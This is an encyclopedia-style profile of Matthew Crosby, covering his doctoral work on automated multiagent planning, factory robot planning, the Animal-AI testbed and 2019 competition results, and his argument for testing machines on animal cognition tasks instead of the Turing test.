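# Matthew Crosby: from automated planning to testing AI with animal cognition tasks

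## Doctoral and early research in automated planning

Matthew Crosby is a computer scientist who trained at the University of Edinburgh and later led the Animal-AI project, which tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems on tasks modelled on experiments with animals. He began in automated planning, the study of programs that work out a sequence of actions in advance. He published on planning from 2011 and took his doctorate in 2014 with the thesis *Multiagent Classical Planning*. According to project documents and papers, he was at Edinburgh in September 2015 and at Heriot-Watt University, in the same city, by October 2016. He later became a Research Fellow on the Kinds of Intelligence project, based in Murray Shanahan's laboratory at Imperial College London, and then a Senior Research Scientist at the AI company DeepMind, according to an undated staff page of the Leverhulme Centre for the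 Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge-led research centre that ran the project.

He published his planning papers as Matthew Crosby, but the Leverhulme Centre's staff page lists him as Matthew McGill and includes papers and a talk that he presented as Crosby. The centre likewise credits *Challenge Accepted* (2019), the article announcing the 2019 Animal-AI competition, to McGill, Beyret and Halina.

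Classical planning, the subject of the thesis, is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, when every action has a fixed, known effect. Crosby's later work concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize reward. Unlike a classical planner, which is given the rules of its world in advance, such a system usually has to learn them from experience. The animal tasks come from comparative cognition, the experimental study of mental abilities across animal species.

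### The question of the thesis

Researchers compare planning programs on the problem sets of the International Planning Competition. Many of these problems involve several actors, such as rovers exploring Mars or trucks delivering packages. A person would plan for each rover separately and then coordinate them, but a standard planner receives all the possible actions as one undivided set.

Crosby's doctoral research, supervised by Michael Rovatsos and Ron Petrick, was in multiagent planning, in which the actions are divided among several agents. He set out to write a program that could find the agents in a planning problem without help from a human expert, and then use them to plan faster. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, sponsored the work, according to the university's record of the thesis.

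Earlier researchers had mostly defined agents by dividing up the actions. One method, by Raz Nissim and colleagues, favoured the division with the least interaction between its parts, which works less well when the agents have to cooperate. The labels in the problem file are not enough to identify the agents either, because a file may label some objects "robot" and others "location", and an author can write the same problem with no labels at all.

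Crosby based his definition of an agent on autonomy. Each agent has an internal state, which is a part of the problem that only its own actions can change. Everything that belongs to no agent is the environment, and agents affect one another only by changing it.

### Finding the agents

The thesis explains the method with a toy problem. Three robots, a, b and c, stand on a grid of five squares. Four squares form a two-by-two block, and the fifth, the reporting square, adjoins one corner of it. Each robot must report from the reporting square, and no two robots can share a square. There are two types of action, "move" and "report".

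A preprocessing step groups the facts of the problem into variables, each with one value at a time. The toy problem has eleven variables. Five record whether each square is free, three record where each robot is, and three record whether each robot has reported. An agent decomposition splits these variables into one set for each agent and a remaining set of public variables, which the agents share.

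The formal test concerns preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action is possible. An action belongs to an agent if at least one of its preconditions involves that agent's variables. A set of variables φ then qualifies as an agent if every action that changes something in φ also belongs to φ. In symbols, for every action a and variable v:

v ∈ φ and v ∈ eff(a) → there is some v′ ∈ pre(a) with v′ ∈ φ

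Here pre(a) and eff(a) are the variables in the action's preconditions and effects. The robots pass because every move that changes a robot's location also has a precondition on that location. The squares fail because a move frees the square the robot leaves but has no precondition on whether that square was free.

Many decompositions can pass the test, because two agents combined still count as one. Crosby therefore preferred the decomposition with the fewest public variables and broke ties by choosing the one with the most agents. He also ruled out joint actions, which have preconditions on the internal states of two agents.

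The algorithm uses the causal graph, a dependency diagram that planners already used. An arrow runs from one variable to another if some action that changes the second has a precondition on the first. In the toy problem, the robots' locations and the free squares depend on each other in both directions, so every variable has an incoming arrow and the algorithm has no obvious place to start. Crosby modified the graph by dropping a pair of opposing arrows when a single action produces both. In the thesis's diagram of the modified graph, only three separate arrows remain, each running from a robot's location to whether that robot has reported.

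The candidate agents are the variables that now have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, which here are the three locations. The algorithm adds to each candidate set any variable whose incoming arrows all come from inside that set, so each robot gains its own "reported" variable. It then merges any candidates that share a joint action into a single agent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes. If only one agent is left, the algorithm returns no decomposition. In the toy problem, it returns the three robots as agents and the five squares as the environment.

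Crosby proved that whatever the algorithm returns satisfies the definition. He did not prove that it finds a decomposition whenever one exists.

### Searching for one agent at a time

Splitting a problem makes each part easier, but the parts must then be coordinated, which usually takes more work than solving all of them. ADP (Agent Decomposition Planner), the second main product of the thesis, handles coordination with a simplification that an earlier planner, FF, had made popular. The simplification ignores everything an action undoes. A robot that moves from one square to another then counts as being on both, and the square it left counts as both free and occupied. These situations are impossible, but planning with the simplification is quick, and the length of the resulting plan is a useful estimate of the distance to the real goal.

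At moments the thesis calls coordination points, ADP works out everything each agent could reach on its own in the simplified world, using only its own variables and the public ones. If some goals remain out of reach, ADP pools the results and runs another round from the combined state. It then traces each goal back to the facts from the first round that made it possible. Those facts become subgoals, and ADP assigns each one to the agent that can achieve it most easily. The agent with the most goals and subgoals acts next, and the search follows that agent alone until it has finished or is stuck.

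A smaller version of the toy problem has two robots, with robot a standing between robot b and the reporting square. ADP first gives robot a two goals, to report and to leave its starting square. After reporting, robot a is still in robot b's way, so at a second coordination point ADP gives it the subgoal of leaving the reporting square. Robot a steps back onto its starting square and blocks robot b again. It cannot return to the reporting square because the search has already visited that state, so it moves aside and robot b gets through. The route is clumsy, but ADP finds it without searching over combinations of both robots' moves.

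The score h = h_G + h_L guides the search. The local part, h_L, estimates how far the current agent is from its own goals. The global part is h_G = M·r + N·g, where r is the number of rounds needed to reach every goal and g is the number of goals still unmet. The constants M and N are large enough that reducing r always counts for more than reducing g, and reducing g always counts for more than local progress. The score sets the order of the search but rules nothing out, so ADP will eventually find a plan if there is one.

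Crosby had first tried a more obvious design, in which agents exchanged information every time an action changed the environment. This was slower than FF because it rebuilt the whole undivided problem with extra bookkeeping. Sharing information once per round instead made the method worthwhile.

### Results on the competition problems

Crosby ran the decomposition algorithm on 36 domains from the planning competitions. A domain is a type of problem, such as Rovers, and contains many individual problems. The algorithm found agents in 15 of the domains, taking less than a hundredth of a second per problem. In Rovers it found as many agents as there were rovers, except in the first two problems, which each contain a single rover and for which it correctly returned nothing. It also included the state of some rovers' cameras as part of those rovers, which hand-made decompositions had not done.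 In one Airport problem, 4 of the 1,277 variables were enough to assign all 15,039 actions to four aeroplanes.

It found nothing in the card game Freecell, where a card's position is defined by the card beneath it, so no card has a state of its own. It also found nothing in Sokoban, a puzzle in which one player pushes crates, but when Crosby added more players, it did separate them.

He then compared ADP with two single-agent planners, FF and LAMA, all three built on the same software and limited to five minutes per problem. The comparison with FF is more informative, since ADP without a decomposition is more or less the same as FF. The times below are totals in seconds for the problems that all three planners solved.

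| Domain | Agents found | ADP | FF | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | aeroplanes | 0.89 | 148 | 68 |
| Depot | trucks | 155 | 285 | 171 |
| Driverlog | trucks | 27.4 | 68.9 | 30.5 |
| Elevators | lifts | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Floortile | robots and their colours | 3.61 | 57 | 297 |
| Logistics (1998) | trucks and aeroplanes | 20.4 | 388 | 191 |
| Mystery | no obvious agents | 0.07 | 1.84 | 4.11 |
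| Pathways | no obvious agents | 112 | 204 | 9.46 |
| Rovers | rovers | 1.25 | 30 | 169 |
| Satellites | satellites | 9.4 | 149 | 135 |
| Storage | hoists | 15.1 | 1.52 | 4.22 |
| Tpp | trucks | 0.27 | 36 | 94.2 |
| Transport | trucks | 0.95 | 100 | 41.1 |
| Woodworking | some parts, and saws | 80.8 | 67.9 | 241 |
| Zenotravel | aeroplanes | 0.5 | 2.91 | 4.99 |

ADP had the lowest total time in 12 of the 15 domains. (The text of the thesis gives 2.33 seconds for Rovers, but the individual times add up to the 1.25 in its table.) A multiagent method should do well in Satellites, where the agents never depend on what the others have done. The win in Logistics is the most interesting because packages there have to pass between trucks and aeroplanes, and the first problem needed three rounds of pooling before every goal was reachable. ADP was still about nineteen times faster than FF.

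Such totals can understate or overstate ADP's advantage. The Elevators row covers only the one problem that FF solved, although ADP solved all sixteen that the thesis lists and LAMA solved five. In Pathways, FF spent 201 of its 204 seconds on one problem. On the other eighteen, FF took about 3 seconds in total and ADP about 112, so the decomposition was mostly a hindrance there.

In Storage, ADP was about ten times slower than FF and failed on three problems that both other planners solved. In Depot, more than 90% of the actions belonged to no particular agent, and LAMA was faster than ADP on most problems, although its total time was higher. FF had a lower total time than ADP in Woodworking, but ADP solved six problems there that FF did not. Airport exposed a weakness in ADP's design. One aeroplane can permanently block another, and ADP does not detect this until the next coordination point,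 when it may have to backtrack through many useless states. ADP failed on three Airport problems that FF solved, but it was the only planner to solve thirteen others.

Crosby proposed a combined planner that would use ADP when the algorithm found agents and a single-agent planner otherwise. This is a sensible use of the results, although those for Storage and Pathways suggest that finding agents is not by itself enough reason to switch to ADP. Crosby, Rovatsos and Petrick had presented an earlier version of both algorithms in *Automated Agent Decomposition for Classical Planning* at the 2013 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling. They expected the approach to work best where agents interact little, but the Logistics times suggest that it also works well where agents interact somewhat more.

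### Selfish agents and simultaneous actions

In the last part of his thesis, Crosby dropped two simplifying assumptions. The first is that all agents share a goal. He and Rovatsos had published a short paper on self-interested agents in 2011, and the thesis adds a new account of when a joint plan is stable, meaning that no group of agents would gain by abandoning it. Under existing accounts, the agents left behind were assumed to do nothing. Crosby objected that planning agents look ahead, so he required any group considering leaving to take into account the best response of the remaining agents. Checking this takes an enormous amount of computation, and he found a method only for "safe" problems, in which no agent can gain by harming another. Even for these, an existing planner performed poorly on the problems that the method produced. The second assumption is that agents act one at a time.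 To allow simultaneous actions, he attached limits to objects, so that a boat might need at least two rowers and a doorway might admit at most one person. He translated these problems into a form that an ordinary planner could solve in principle, but the translation grew exponentially with the number of agents.

*A Single-Agent Approach to Multiagent Planning*, a paper by Crosby, Anders Jonsson and Rovatsos at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence later in 2014, removed that obstacle. Jonsson had been one of the thesis's examiners. The method breaks each joint action into a sequence of single steps in which one agent starts the action, others join, and the last one ends it. A counter tracks how many have joined, and the action can end only when the number is within the limits. With n agents, the translated problem has at most 2n times the total number of individual actions. Five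 agents with ten actions each could combine them in 100,000 ways, but the translation needs no more than 500 actions. A final step merges the single steps back into simultaneous ones. The finished plan may not be optimal, and during the search agents can act jointly on only one set of objects at a time. The paper reports that the method solved large problems that were beyond most multiagent planners.

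### The 2015 competition

In the thesis, Crosby judged whether the agents his program found were the ones a person would expect. The 2015 Competition of Distributed and Multi-Agent Planners offered a more independent check, because its organisers had specified the agents in each domain beforehand. ADP ignored their specification and worked out its own agents. *ADP an Agent Decomposition Planner CoDMAP 2015* (Crosby, 2015) reports that it found usable decompositions in nine of the twelve domains and matched the organisers' exactly in five: Elevators, Logistics, Rovers, Satellites and Zenotravel.

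Some of the mismatches were small, as in the Taxi domain, where the organisers had counted the passengers as agents too and ADP found only the taxis. Others were stranger. In one Depot decomposition, a single agent consisted of every crate. The thesis had reported agents in all 20 Driverlog problems, but ADP now gave no usable result there because the drivers and trucks it identified shared joint actions. Crosby predicted poor performance in Woodworking and Wireless, two domains with odd decompositions. He also entered an older version of the program with a known bug, which carried over part of the score from the wrong state, out of curiosity because other research had suggested that a little randomness can help a search.

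### Planning for factory robots

During the same years Crosby worked with Petrick on STAMINA, a European Union project that ran from 2013 to 2017 and whose partners included the car maker PSA Peugeot Citroën. The job of the project's robots was kitting, which means collecting the parts for an order and delivering them together. The Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt team built the planning software. A September 2015 project report by Toscano, Crosby and Petrick lists Crosby, then at Edinburgh, as co-author of the section on the mission planner, the component that divides orders among the robots.

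In *Centralised High-Level Planning for a Robot Fleet*, Crosby and Petrick found that existing decomposition-based methods produced plans quickly enough but divided the work badly, so they developed new methods to reduce the total time the fleet would need. ADP has the same limitation because it stops at the first plan it finds and its score does not reward an even division of labour. This leaves robots idle in a factory, though it hardly matters on a benchmark that measures planning time.

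A second planner ran on each robot. Crosby and Petrick (2016), by then at Heriot-Watt, describe how it turned an assignment into a sequence of skills in SkiROS, the robots' skill-based control software. The program generated the planning problem from the robot's model of the world and its list of skills, so nobody had to write one by hand for each task. *Integrating Mission and Task Planning in an Industrial Robotics Framework* (2017), by Crosby, Petrick, Francesco Rovida and Volker Krüger, combined the two levels of planning and demonstrated them on a kitting task in a real factory. *Integrating Mission, Logistics, and Task Planning for Skills-Based Robot Control*, a related paper by Crosby, Petrick and colleagues, connected the planners to the factory's production software and tested the system on kitting for cars. Crosby also co-wrote, with nine others, a journal article on testing the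 STAMINA robots, which appeared in 2019, the year of the Animal-AI competition.

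## The Animal-AI tests and the 2019 competition

Crosby joined Shanahan's group at Imperial as a postdoctoral researcher on the Kinds of Intelligence programme, which studies intelligence in machines, humans and other animals. He arrived some time between October 2016, when he was at Heriot-Watt, and December 2017, when he gave an interview at NIPS, a machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The interview became a TWIML podcast episode, *Philosophy of Intelligence with Matthew Crosby*, which describes him as an Imperial researcher on the programme. Its topics include predictive processing, the theory that brains perceive the world by constantly predicting their sensory input.

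His collaborators came from several fields. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, had joined DeepMind in 2017, according to his Imperial College London biography. Marta Halina, whom the University of Cambridge lists as the programme's director, is a philosopher of science who works on comparative cognition. Lucy Cheke, a Cambridge psychologist, had spent many years assessing learning and memory in animals, children and adults, according to her OECD speaker profile. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had written on how to evaluate AI by its abilities instead of its scores on particular tasks. Crosby had already worked with Halina, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo on *Mapping Intelligence*, a 2017 paper on comparing AI with other kinds of intelligence, according to PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. Benjamin Beyret was a research assistant at Imperial in 2019 and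 2020, according to the Leverhulme Centre's page on the competition article by McGill and colleagues. He was first author on the paper about the simulated arena, and the project kept its code in his online repositories.

### The problem with existing tests

Before the launch, Crosby told IEEE Spectrum that the idea for the project came from conversations with researchers who study animal intelligence (*Animal-AI Olympics Tests AI on Intelligence Tasks for Crows and Chimps*). An animal in an unfamiliar contraption will often work out how to get the food, but an AI system trained for one task, he said, "just fails to behave" in a new setting.

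Crosby, Beyret and Halina published *The Animal AI Olympics* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The Leverhulme Centre lists the article as *Challenge Accepted*. In it, they gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that can learn to play many board games better than people do but needs extensive retraining before it can play a new one.

Standard tests did not expose this weakness because the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the effect with mazes. They used one learning algorithm to train two kinds of agent, which are programs that control a body in the simulation. One kind practised only on two-by-two mazes, with a new arrangement each time. The other never saw a maze and practised among randomly placed walls, with more walls added as it improved. The team then tested the best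 agent of each kind on four types of maze.

| Test maze | Trained on 2×2 mazes | Trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 99% | 64% |
| 3×3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The first agent's 99% score on the familiar layout was therefore a poor predictor of how well it could navigate mazes in general. On circular mazes, it did barely better than an agent that had never trained on a maze. The maze-trained agent still scored higher on every layout, though its lead shrank from 35 percentage points on the first to two on the last, so the experiment does not show that varied training is better.

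### Controls from animal experiments

Psychologists face a similar problem, because an animal can get the food by repeating whatever worked last time. Crosby's example in the interview was an experiment with upside-down cups. The experimenter hides food under cup A several times, then moves it to cup B in full view. Chimpanzees go straight to cup B, but many other animals go back to cup A.

Researchers in comparative cognition design experiments to separate these explanations. The task should require the ability under study, and the animal should already meet the task's other requirements, such as being able to move and wanting the food. The experimenter removes cues that would give the answer away, such as a scent trail in a maze. Researchers often record only the animal's first attempt, and they test the same ability with several different pieces of apparatus so that the animal can't succeed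 in all of them with a single memorised routine.

The Animal-AI team adopted most of these rules. It kept the test tasks secret, so that agents would not have seen them before, and tested each ability in many ways. The assumption about basic skills was harder to adopt. A rat brought into a laboratory can already walk around an obstacle and wants to eat, but a newly created agent can do nothing. The team therefore released a practice arena with all the objects used in the tests, and included simple tests of whether an agent could reach food.

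### The arena and the testbed

The Animal-AI environment is a square, fenced arena, 40 units on each side, built with the Unity game engine. The agent's body is a ball one unit wide. At each step it can push itself forward or backward, turn a few degrees left or right, or do neither. It cannot grip things, but it can push boxes and L-shaped or U-shaped objects, and climb ramps. Walls and tunnels can be opaque or transparent.

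The agent receives a colour image from a single camera and a reading of its own speed. In the competition, the image was 84 by 84 pixels. The agent gets no map or list of objects. The experimenter can turn off the lights, which makes the image black.

Food takes the form of coloured balls. A green ball gives a reward equal to its diameter, between 1 and 5, and ends the episode. A yellow ball gives the same reward but ends the episode only if no other food is left. Touching a red ball gives a penalty equal to its diameter and ends the episode. Some areas of the floor also carry penalties. The agent loses 1/T at each time step, where T is the number of steps allowed, so an agent that does nothing finishes with −1.

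*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes 300 tasks built in this arena, each in three slightly different versions, or 900 configurations in all. For the competition, the team sorted the tasks into ten categories of 30, and the paper regroups them into 12. Ten of the 12 have direct parallels in animal research or check basic skills. The other two are specific to AI. "Weak generalisation" tasks change the colours of objects or add something unexpected, such as a roof, and "internal models" tasks turn off the lights. An agent passes a configuration if its total reward exceeds a set threshold, which usually means collecting as much food as possible before time runs out.

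An experimenter working with animals can intervene during a test, for example by ending a trial as soon as the animal has chosen between two plates. Nothing outside the arena can change an Animal-AI test once it has started, so the team imitated such forced choices with raised blue platforms. The agent can roll off either side but cannot climb back up, which makes its choice final. The first version of the arena could not reproduce some other experiments. It had no liquids, for example, which ruled out an experiment Crosby had described to *IEEE Spectrum*, in which crows drop stones into a tube to raise the water level and bring food within reach.

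### Two of the tests

The delayed gratification tests are based on experiments in which great apes could take a bowl of food immediately or wait while a person added more. In the arena, a green ball lies within easy reach while a yellow one rolls slowly towards the agent along a rail or down a ramp. Suppose each is worth 1. An agent that takes the green ball after a tenth of the allotted time ends the episode with a score of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent that waits to take the yellow ball first, then takes the green one halfway through the allotted time, scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Waiting always earns a higher score if the agent finishes in time, because any yellow ball is worth at least 1 and the time penalty for a whole episode is only 1. To pass reliably, the agent has to resist food it can already reach and anticipate from the yellow ball's motion that more is coming.

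Object permanence means knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. In these tests, the food moves out of view and the agent still has to get it. Once the food is gone, the camera image looks the same as if there had never been any, so an agent that reacts only to the current image can't tell where to go. Chicks a few days old can search for an object they no longer see. In one type of experiment, an object the chick has become attached to disappears near two screens, one of them too small to hide it. The researchers watch where the chick searches, because a subject that explores everywhere will sometimes find a hidden object by luck.

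### The competition

The Animal-AI Olympics ran from 1 July to 1 November 2019, according to its official instructions. The team first announced 100 tasks and had tripled the number by the launch. Prizes totalled $32,000, including $10,000 of cloud computing credit shared among the top 20 entries at the halfway point. First place was worth $7,500 and second place $6,000, and a separate $5,000 prize went to the most biologically plausible entry. In Digital Trends' *Animal-A.I. Olympics will test bots against the latest animal intelligence tests*, Crosby advised entrants to "make an agent that behaves like an animal", one that always seeks more food and explores when it sees none.

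Entrants could build any training arenas from the published objects. They had the name and a brief description of each category, along with sample arenas for the first seven. When they submitted an agent, they learned only how many tests it had passed in each category. This kept the tasks hidden, although repeated submissions still gave entrants some guidance.

About 60 teams took part, and most used reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. Denys Makoviichuk won with an entry called Trrrrr. Ironbar came second and Sirius third, according to *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020) by GoodAI, the Prague research company that sponsored the contest.

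Makoviichuk designed training arenas by hand, with some features randomised, and trained an agent in them. He then watched how it behaved on tests he had made himself, changed the arenas, the algorithm or the rewards to correct the problems he saw, and repeated the process. He used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common learning algorithm that improves an agent's behaviour in small steps. One part of the agent's neural network processed the image and passed the result to another part with a memory, which could retain information about things no longer in view. He also gave the agent a small extra reward for moving upwards, which taught it to seek out ramps.

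That reward shows how much an entrant's own insight could contribute to a score. Makoviichuk had worked out that ramps would be useful, and the agent only had to learn to seek them out. Beyret and colleagues had also pointed out that when entrants design their own training, a higher score may come from a better algorithm or from better practice arenas, and no one can tell which from the score alone. The contest therefore compared each entrant's algorithm and training together.

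### Results in 2019

The team wrote a simple agent by hand as a baseline. It counts the food-coloured and danger-coloured pixels on the left and right sides of the image, then heads towards food and away from danger. It does not learn or remember anything. The last column below gives the average score of the entries that passed more tests overall than this baseline. The best scores in different rows may come from different entries.

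| Category | Configurations | Baseline (%) | Best entry (%) | Mean of better entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7 | 75.6 | 61.0 |
| Y-mazes | 69 | 72.5 | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4 | 51.9 | 30.5 |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 0.0 | 25.9 | 14.3 |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1 | 50.0 | 29.0 |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
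| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Numerosity | 90 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Weak generalisation | 90 | 26.7 | 54.4 | 35.0 |
| Internal models | 90 | 28.9 | 57.8 | 40.5 |

In 2019, trained agents could usually reach food they could see and choose between two visible rewards, but they mostly failed when they had to reason about hidden food or use an object to get food. The best object permanence score was 23 of 90, by Ironbar, and the best tool use score was 12 of 126. The best delayed gratification score was 16 of 30 according to the Animal-AI Olympics results site, slightly higher than the paper's figure. Three entries passed all nine T-maze configurations, in which the agent cannot see both arms at once.

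Halfway through the competition, the leading entries had scored around 40% overall. Beyret and colleagues put human performance close to 100% and wrote that some animals had passed most of the tests, though only animals such as crows and chimpanzees had passed the hardest. The comparison with animals is approximate because they had done the original experiments, not the simulated versions. In 2020 the team was still running experiments to compare animals, people and agents directly.

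The baseline is also a check on the tests. It scored zero on detours, where the agent has to move away from food to reach it, and on object permanence, as expected if those tests require more than chasing visible food. But it passed 41.1% of the numerosity tests, in which the agent has to choose the side with more food. A rule that compares the amount of food colour on each side will often choose correctly without any grasp of number. The baseline also passed about a third of the delayed gratification tests, although it cannot anticipate anything. Crosby, Beyret and Halina had written that solving every task in a category would demonstrate a real cognitive capacity. The baseline's results show why a partial score in these categories is much weaker evidence.

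On three categories, the better entries scored lower on average than the baseline, by about ten percentage points on support and gravity, three on delayed gratification and less than half a point on numerosity. Crosby and colleagues explain only the largest gap. They watched the agents and found that many did not recognise food in the upper half of their view. The likely reason is that they had trained mainly with food on the ground and had never learned that food higher up was worth having. The baseline counted coloured pixels wherever they appeared, so it did not have this problem.

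This makes the gravity scores hard to interpret. The tests were meant to show whether an agent could predict where supported or falling food would end up, but an agent that does not recognise the food fails before it needs to make that prediction. The introductory tests were supposed to detect missing skills like this one, but they evidently did not, and the problem was found only by observing the agents directly.

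### Which agents counted as general

An agent can earn a high total by doing fairly well at everything or very well at a few things. To distinguish the two, Crosby and colleagues used a method that Hernández-Orallo had developed with Fernando Martínez-Plumed. They left out the introductory category and calculated the average of each agent's category scores and their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Of two agents with the same average, the one with the smaller standard deviation counts as more general.

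The most specialised agent possible would score 100% in some categories and zero in the others. The standard deviation of its category scores would be √(m(1 − m)), where m is its average score as a fraction. The baseline averages about 23% across the categories in the table, excluding the introductory one. A fully specialised agent with that average would have a standard deviation of about 42 percentage points, compared with about 22 for the baseline.

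The team also set a threshold for calling an agent relatively general, based on scores spread evenly between bad and good. An entry qualified if the spread of its scores was below that threshold. Only Trrrrr and Ironbar, the top two entries overall, qualified. Both scored points on tasks where most others scored almost none. Trrrrr had the best score on the detour tasks that used barriers, 12 of 36, while the top ten teams averaged 12%. Ironbar passed 23 object permanence tasks, while the top ten averaged 9%. Ironbar was also the best at using ramps, with 10 of 27, even though Makoviichuk had used a special reward for climbing.

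"General" overstates the ability of agents that failed most of the object permanence and tool use tests. The measure also depends on the tests. Tool use was so hard and Y-mazes were so easy that almost any competent entry would have uneven scores. Even the hand-coded baseline, which used only one strategy, fell very close to the line.

After the contest, the team published all 900 configurations. Other researchers could now study the tests and watch recordings of the agents, but they could also train agents directly on the tasks, which would bring back the problem the project had set out to avoid. Beyret and colleagues had asked future users to disclose how they trained their agents, and Crosby and colleagues began adding a new set of hidden tasks. In an April 2020 interview on the podcast Many Minds, Crosby discussed plans for a second Olympics in 2021.

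## His published case for testing machines on animal tasks

Crosby set out the philosophical argument for the Animal-AI tests in *Building Thinking Machines by Solving Animal Cognition Tasks*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in August 2020. The paper compares these tests with the best-known test of machine thought, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Crosby concluded that solving the animal tasks should be the next step towards building a machine that thinks.

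### Turing's question and its replacement

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is the man. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the machine can play the game well.

Crosby calls this move a weak operationalisation, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It replaces a vague question with a measurable test, and passing the test is useful but fallible evidence of the property in question. A machine might pass without thinking, or fail even though it can think. Crosby considered such a test worthwhile because it gives engineers something definite to build. If they succeed, they will either have a thinking machine or be much better placed to return to the original question.

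The danger is that people start aiming at the test itself. Crosby imagined a rule that a painting is important if it has hung in a gallery with at least a certain number of visitors a year. The rule might work as a rough guide, but if artists made it their goal, anyone who knew the right people, or who sneaked in and stuck a picture to the wall, could produce a painting that counted as important. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Crosby thought the same thing had happened to Turing's test, because trying to win the Loebner Prize, a long-running contest based on it, was very different from trying to build a machine that thinks.

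### Five qualities of a good test

Crosby asked for five qualities in a test of this kind. It should be relevant, so that a system can pass only by using abilities connected with the property being tested. It should be expansive, covering as many aspects of the property as possible. Checking whether a large number is odd, for example, is a relevant test of whether it is prime, but far too many other numbers also pass. The test should also be solvable by exemplars, meaning that most things known to have the property pass and few others do. Beating the best human players at the board game Go does not meet this requirement, because almost nobody can do it and the programs that can are not generally considered thinkers.

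The other two qualities are that the test should be unpredictable, so that nobody can pass it with a database of stored answers, and that it should lead to actionable research. Crosby thought this last quality might be the most important, since there are no thinking machines yet and the test is meant to help people build one.

| Quality | Imitation game | Animal-AI testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Only if the judge asks questions that require thought; ignores physical skills | Many tasks require predicting events or reasoning about objects |
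| Expansive | Allows any written question, but covers only what the judge thinks to ask | 900 configurations covering many abilities |
| Solvable by exemplars | Sets the bar at average human performance, which excludes about half of all people | People can pass, and some animal has reportedly passed each of the original animal experiments |
| Unpredictable | Depends on the judge | Yes, while the tasks are secret |
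| Actionable | Inspired progress in AI, but no thinking machine in 70 years | Tasks range from solvable now to needing several breakthroughs |

The evidence on exemplars is weaker than the table suggests. Crosby reported scoring 100% himself, but he had helped design the tasks. He also acknowledged that no single kind of animal, not even the great apes, had passed the whole set, mainly because nobody had tried testing any of them on all the tasks.

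Crosby's main complaint about the imitation game was that it relied on language. He argued that this had encouraged researchers, especially in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and rules, to work from the top down. They modelled advanced reasoning separately from the perception and movement it depends on in animals. Turing had avoided vision because he believed that the brain used most of its storage for visual impressions and only a small part for higher thinking, so a typed conversation looked like the easier problem. By 2020, reinforcement learning systems could learn to play video games from the pixels on the screen, and Crosby thought it was time to try working from the bottom up.

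The lack of a thinking machine after seventy years is weak evidence against the language route. Crosby himself noted that the available hardware had heavily shaped AI research, and slow computers could explain much of the delay. The success of language models since 2020 also bears on this part of his argument.

### Why the tasks had to be secret

Once an AI test is public, engineers can build a system solely to pass it, whereas an animal in a psychology experiment does not know that a test is coming and cannot prepare for it.

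Ordinary machine-learning tests are unlikely to reveal that a program has learned a shortcut, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Crosby gives the example of a program that learns to label animals from photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The program can most easily get the right answer by checking whether the background is green or yellow. It will then label more photographs of the same kind perfectly, but it will label a camel on grass as a cow. The camel on grass is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that it differs systematically from the training examples. Crosby also cites a study in which researchers collected new pictures for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, following the original method as closely as they could. Programs that had scored well on the old pictures did significantly worse on the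 new ones.

Such a test also has to be fair. It is reasonable to test an image classifier on a picture of a camel on grass, but not to expect it to read the word "camel". Crosby's solution resembles a school exam, in which students see the syllabus and some past papers but not the questions. The 2019 competition followed this model. Crosby admitted that fairness is partly a matter of judgement.

Crosby accepted that the testbed no longer qualified once its tasks were public, and said a new hidden set would follow in 2021. His argument therefore implies that whoever runs the tests has to keep inventing secret tasks.

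### What passing every test would prove

The paper's boldest claim is that solving all the tests "would necessitate the conclusion that the agent is a thinking machine". Such an agent could find efficient routes, remember where it had been, and find its way after the lights went out. It could search for objects that had gone out of sight, choose the right tool for a job, and leave a small reward alone when it could infer that more was coming. It could also tell that an empty plate that gains three pieces of food ends up with more than a plate that starts with one piece and gains another. It would do all this from camera images, in situations it had never met before, and Crosby thought it would be hard to deny that it was thinking.

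This claim is stronger than a weak operationalisation can support. If a test is a fallible sign of thinking, passing it doesn't guarantee that the agent thinks, and elsewhere in the paper Crosby says that the testbed is not infallible. It is easier to defend the claim that passing would be strong evidence of thinking. An agent might use a trick to pass any one task, but it would need a great many tricks to pass hundreds of different tasks it had never seen. The easy tests also help to expose luck, because an agent that can climb several ramps in a row but fails when there is only one has probably not learned to use ramps.

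The 2019 competition gives this argument some support. A colour-following agent that Crosby wrote passed 34% of the tests, while the best entries passed about 40%. So about a third of the tests required nothing he would call thinking, but the entrants failed to find shortcuts through most of the rest. They had only four months and the methods of 2019, so such shortcuts may still exist.

### When simple learning looks like reasoning

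Researchers who study animals have long had trouble telling whether an animal is reasoning or only appears to be. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes Clever Hans, a horse in the 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic. His owner was unknowingly giving him the answers through subtle cues.

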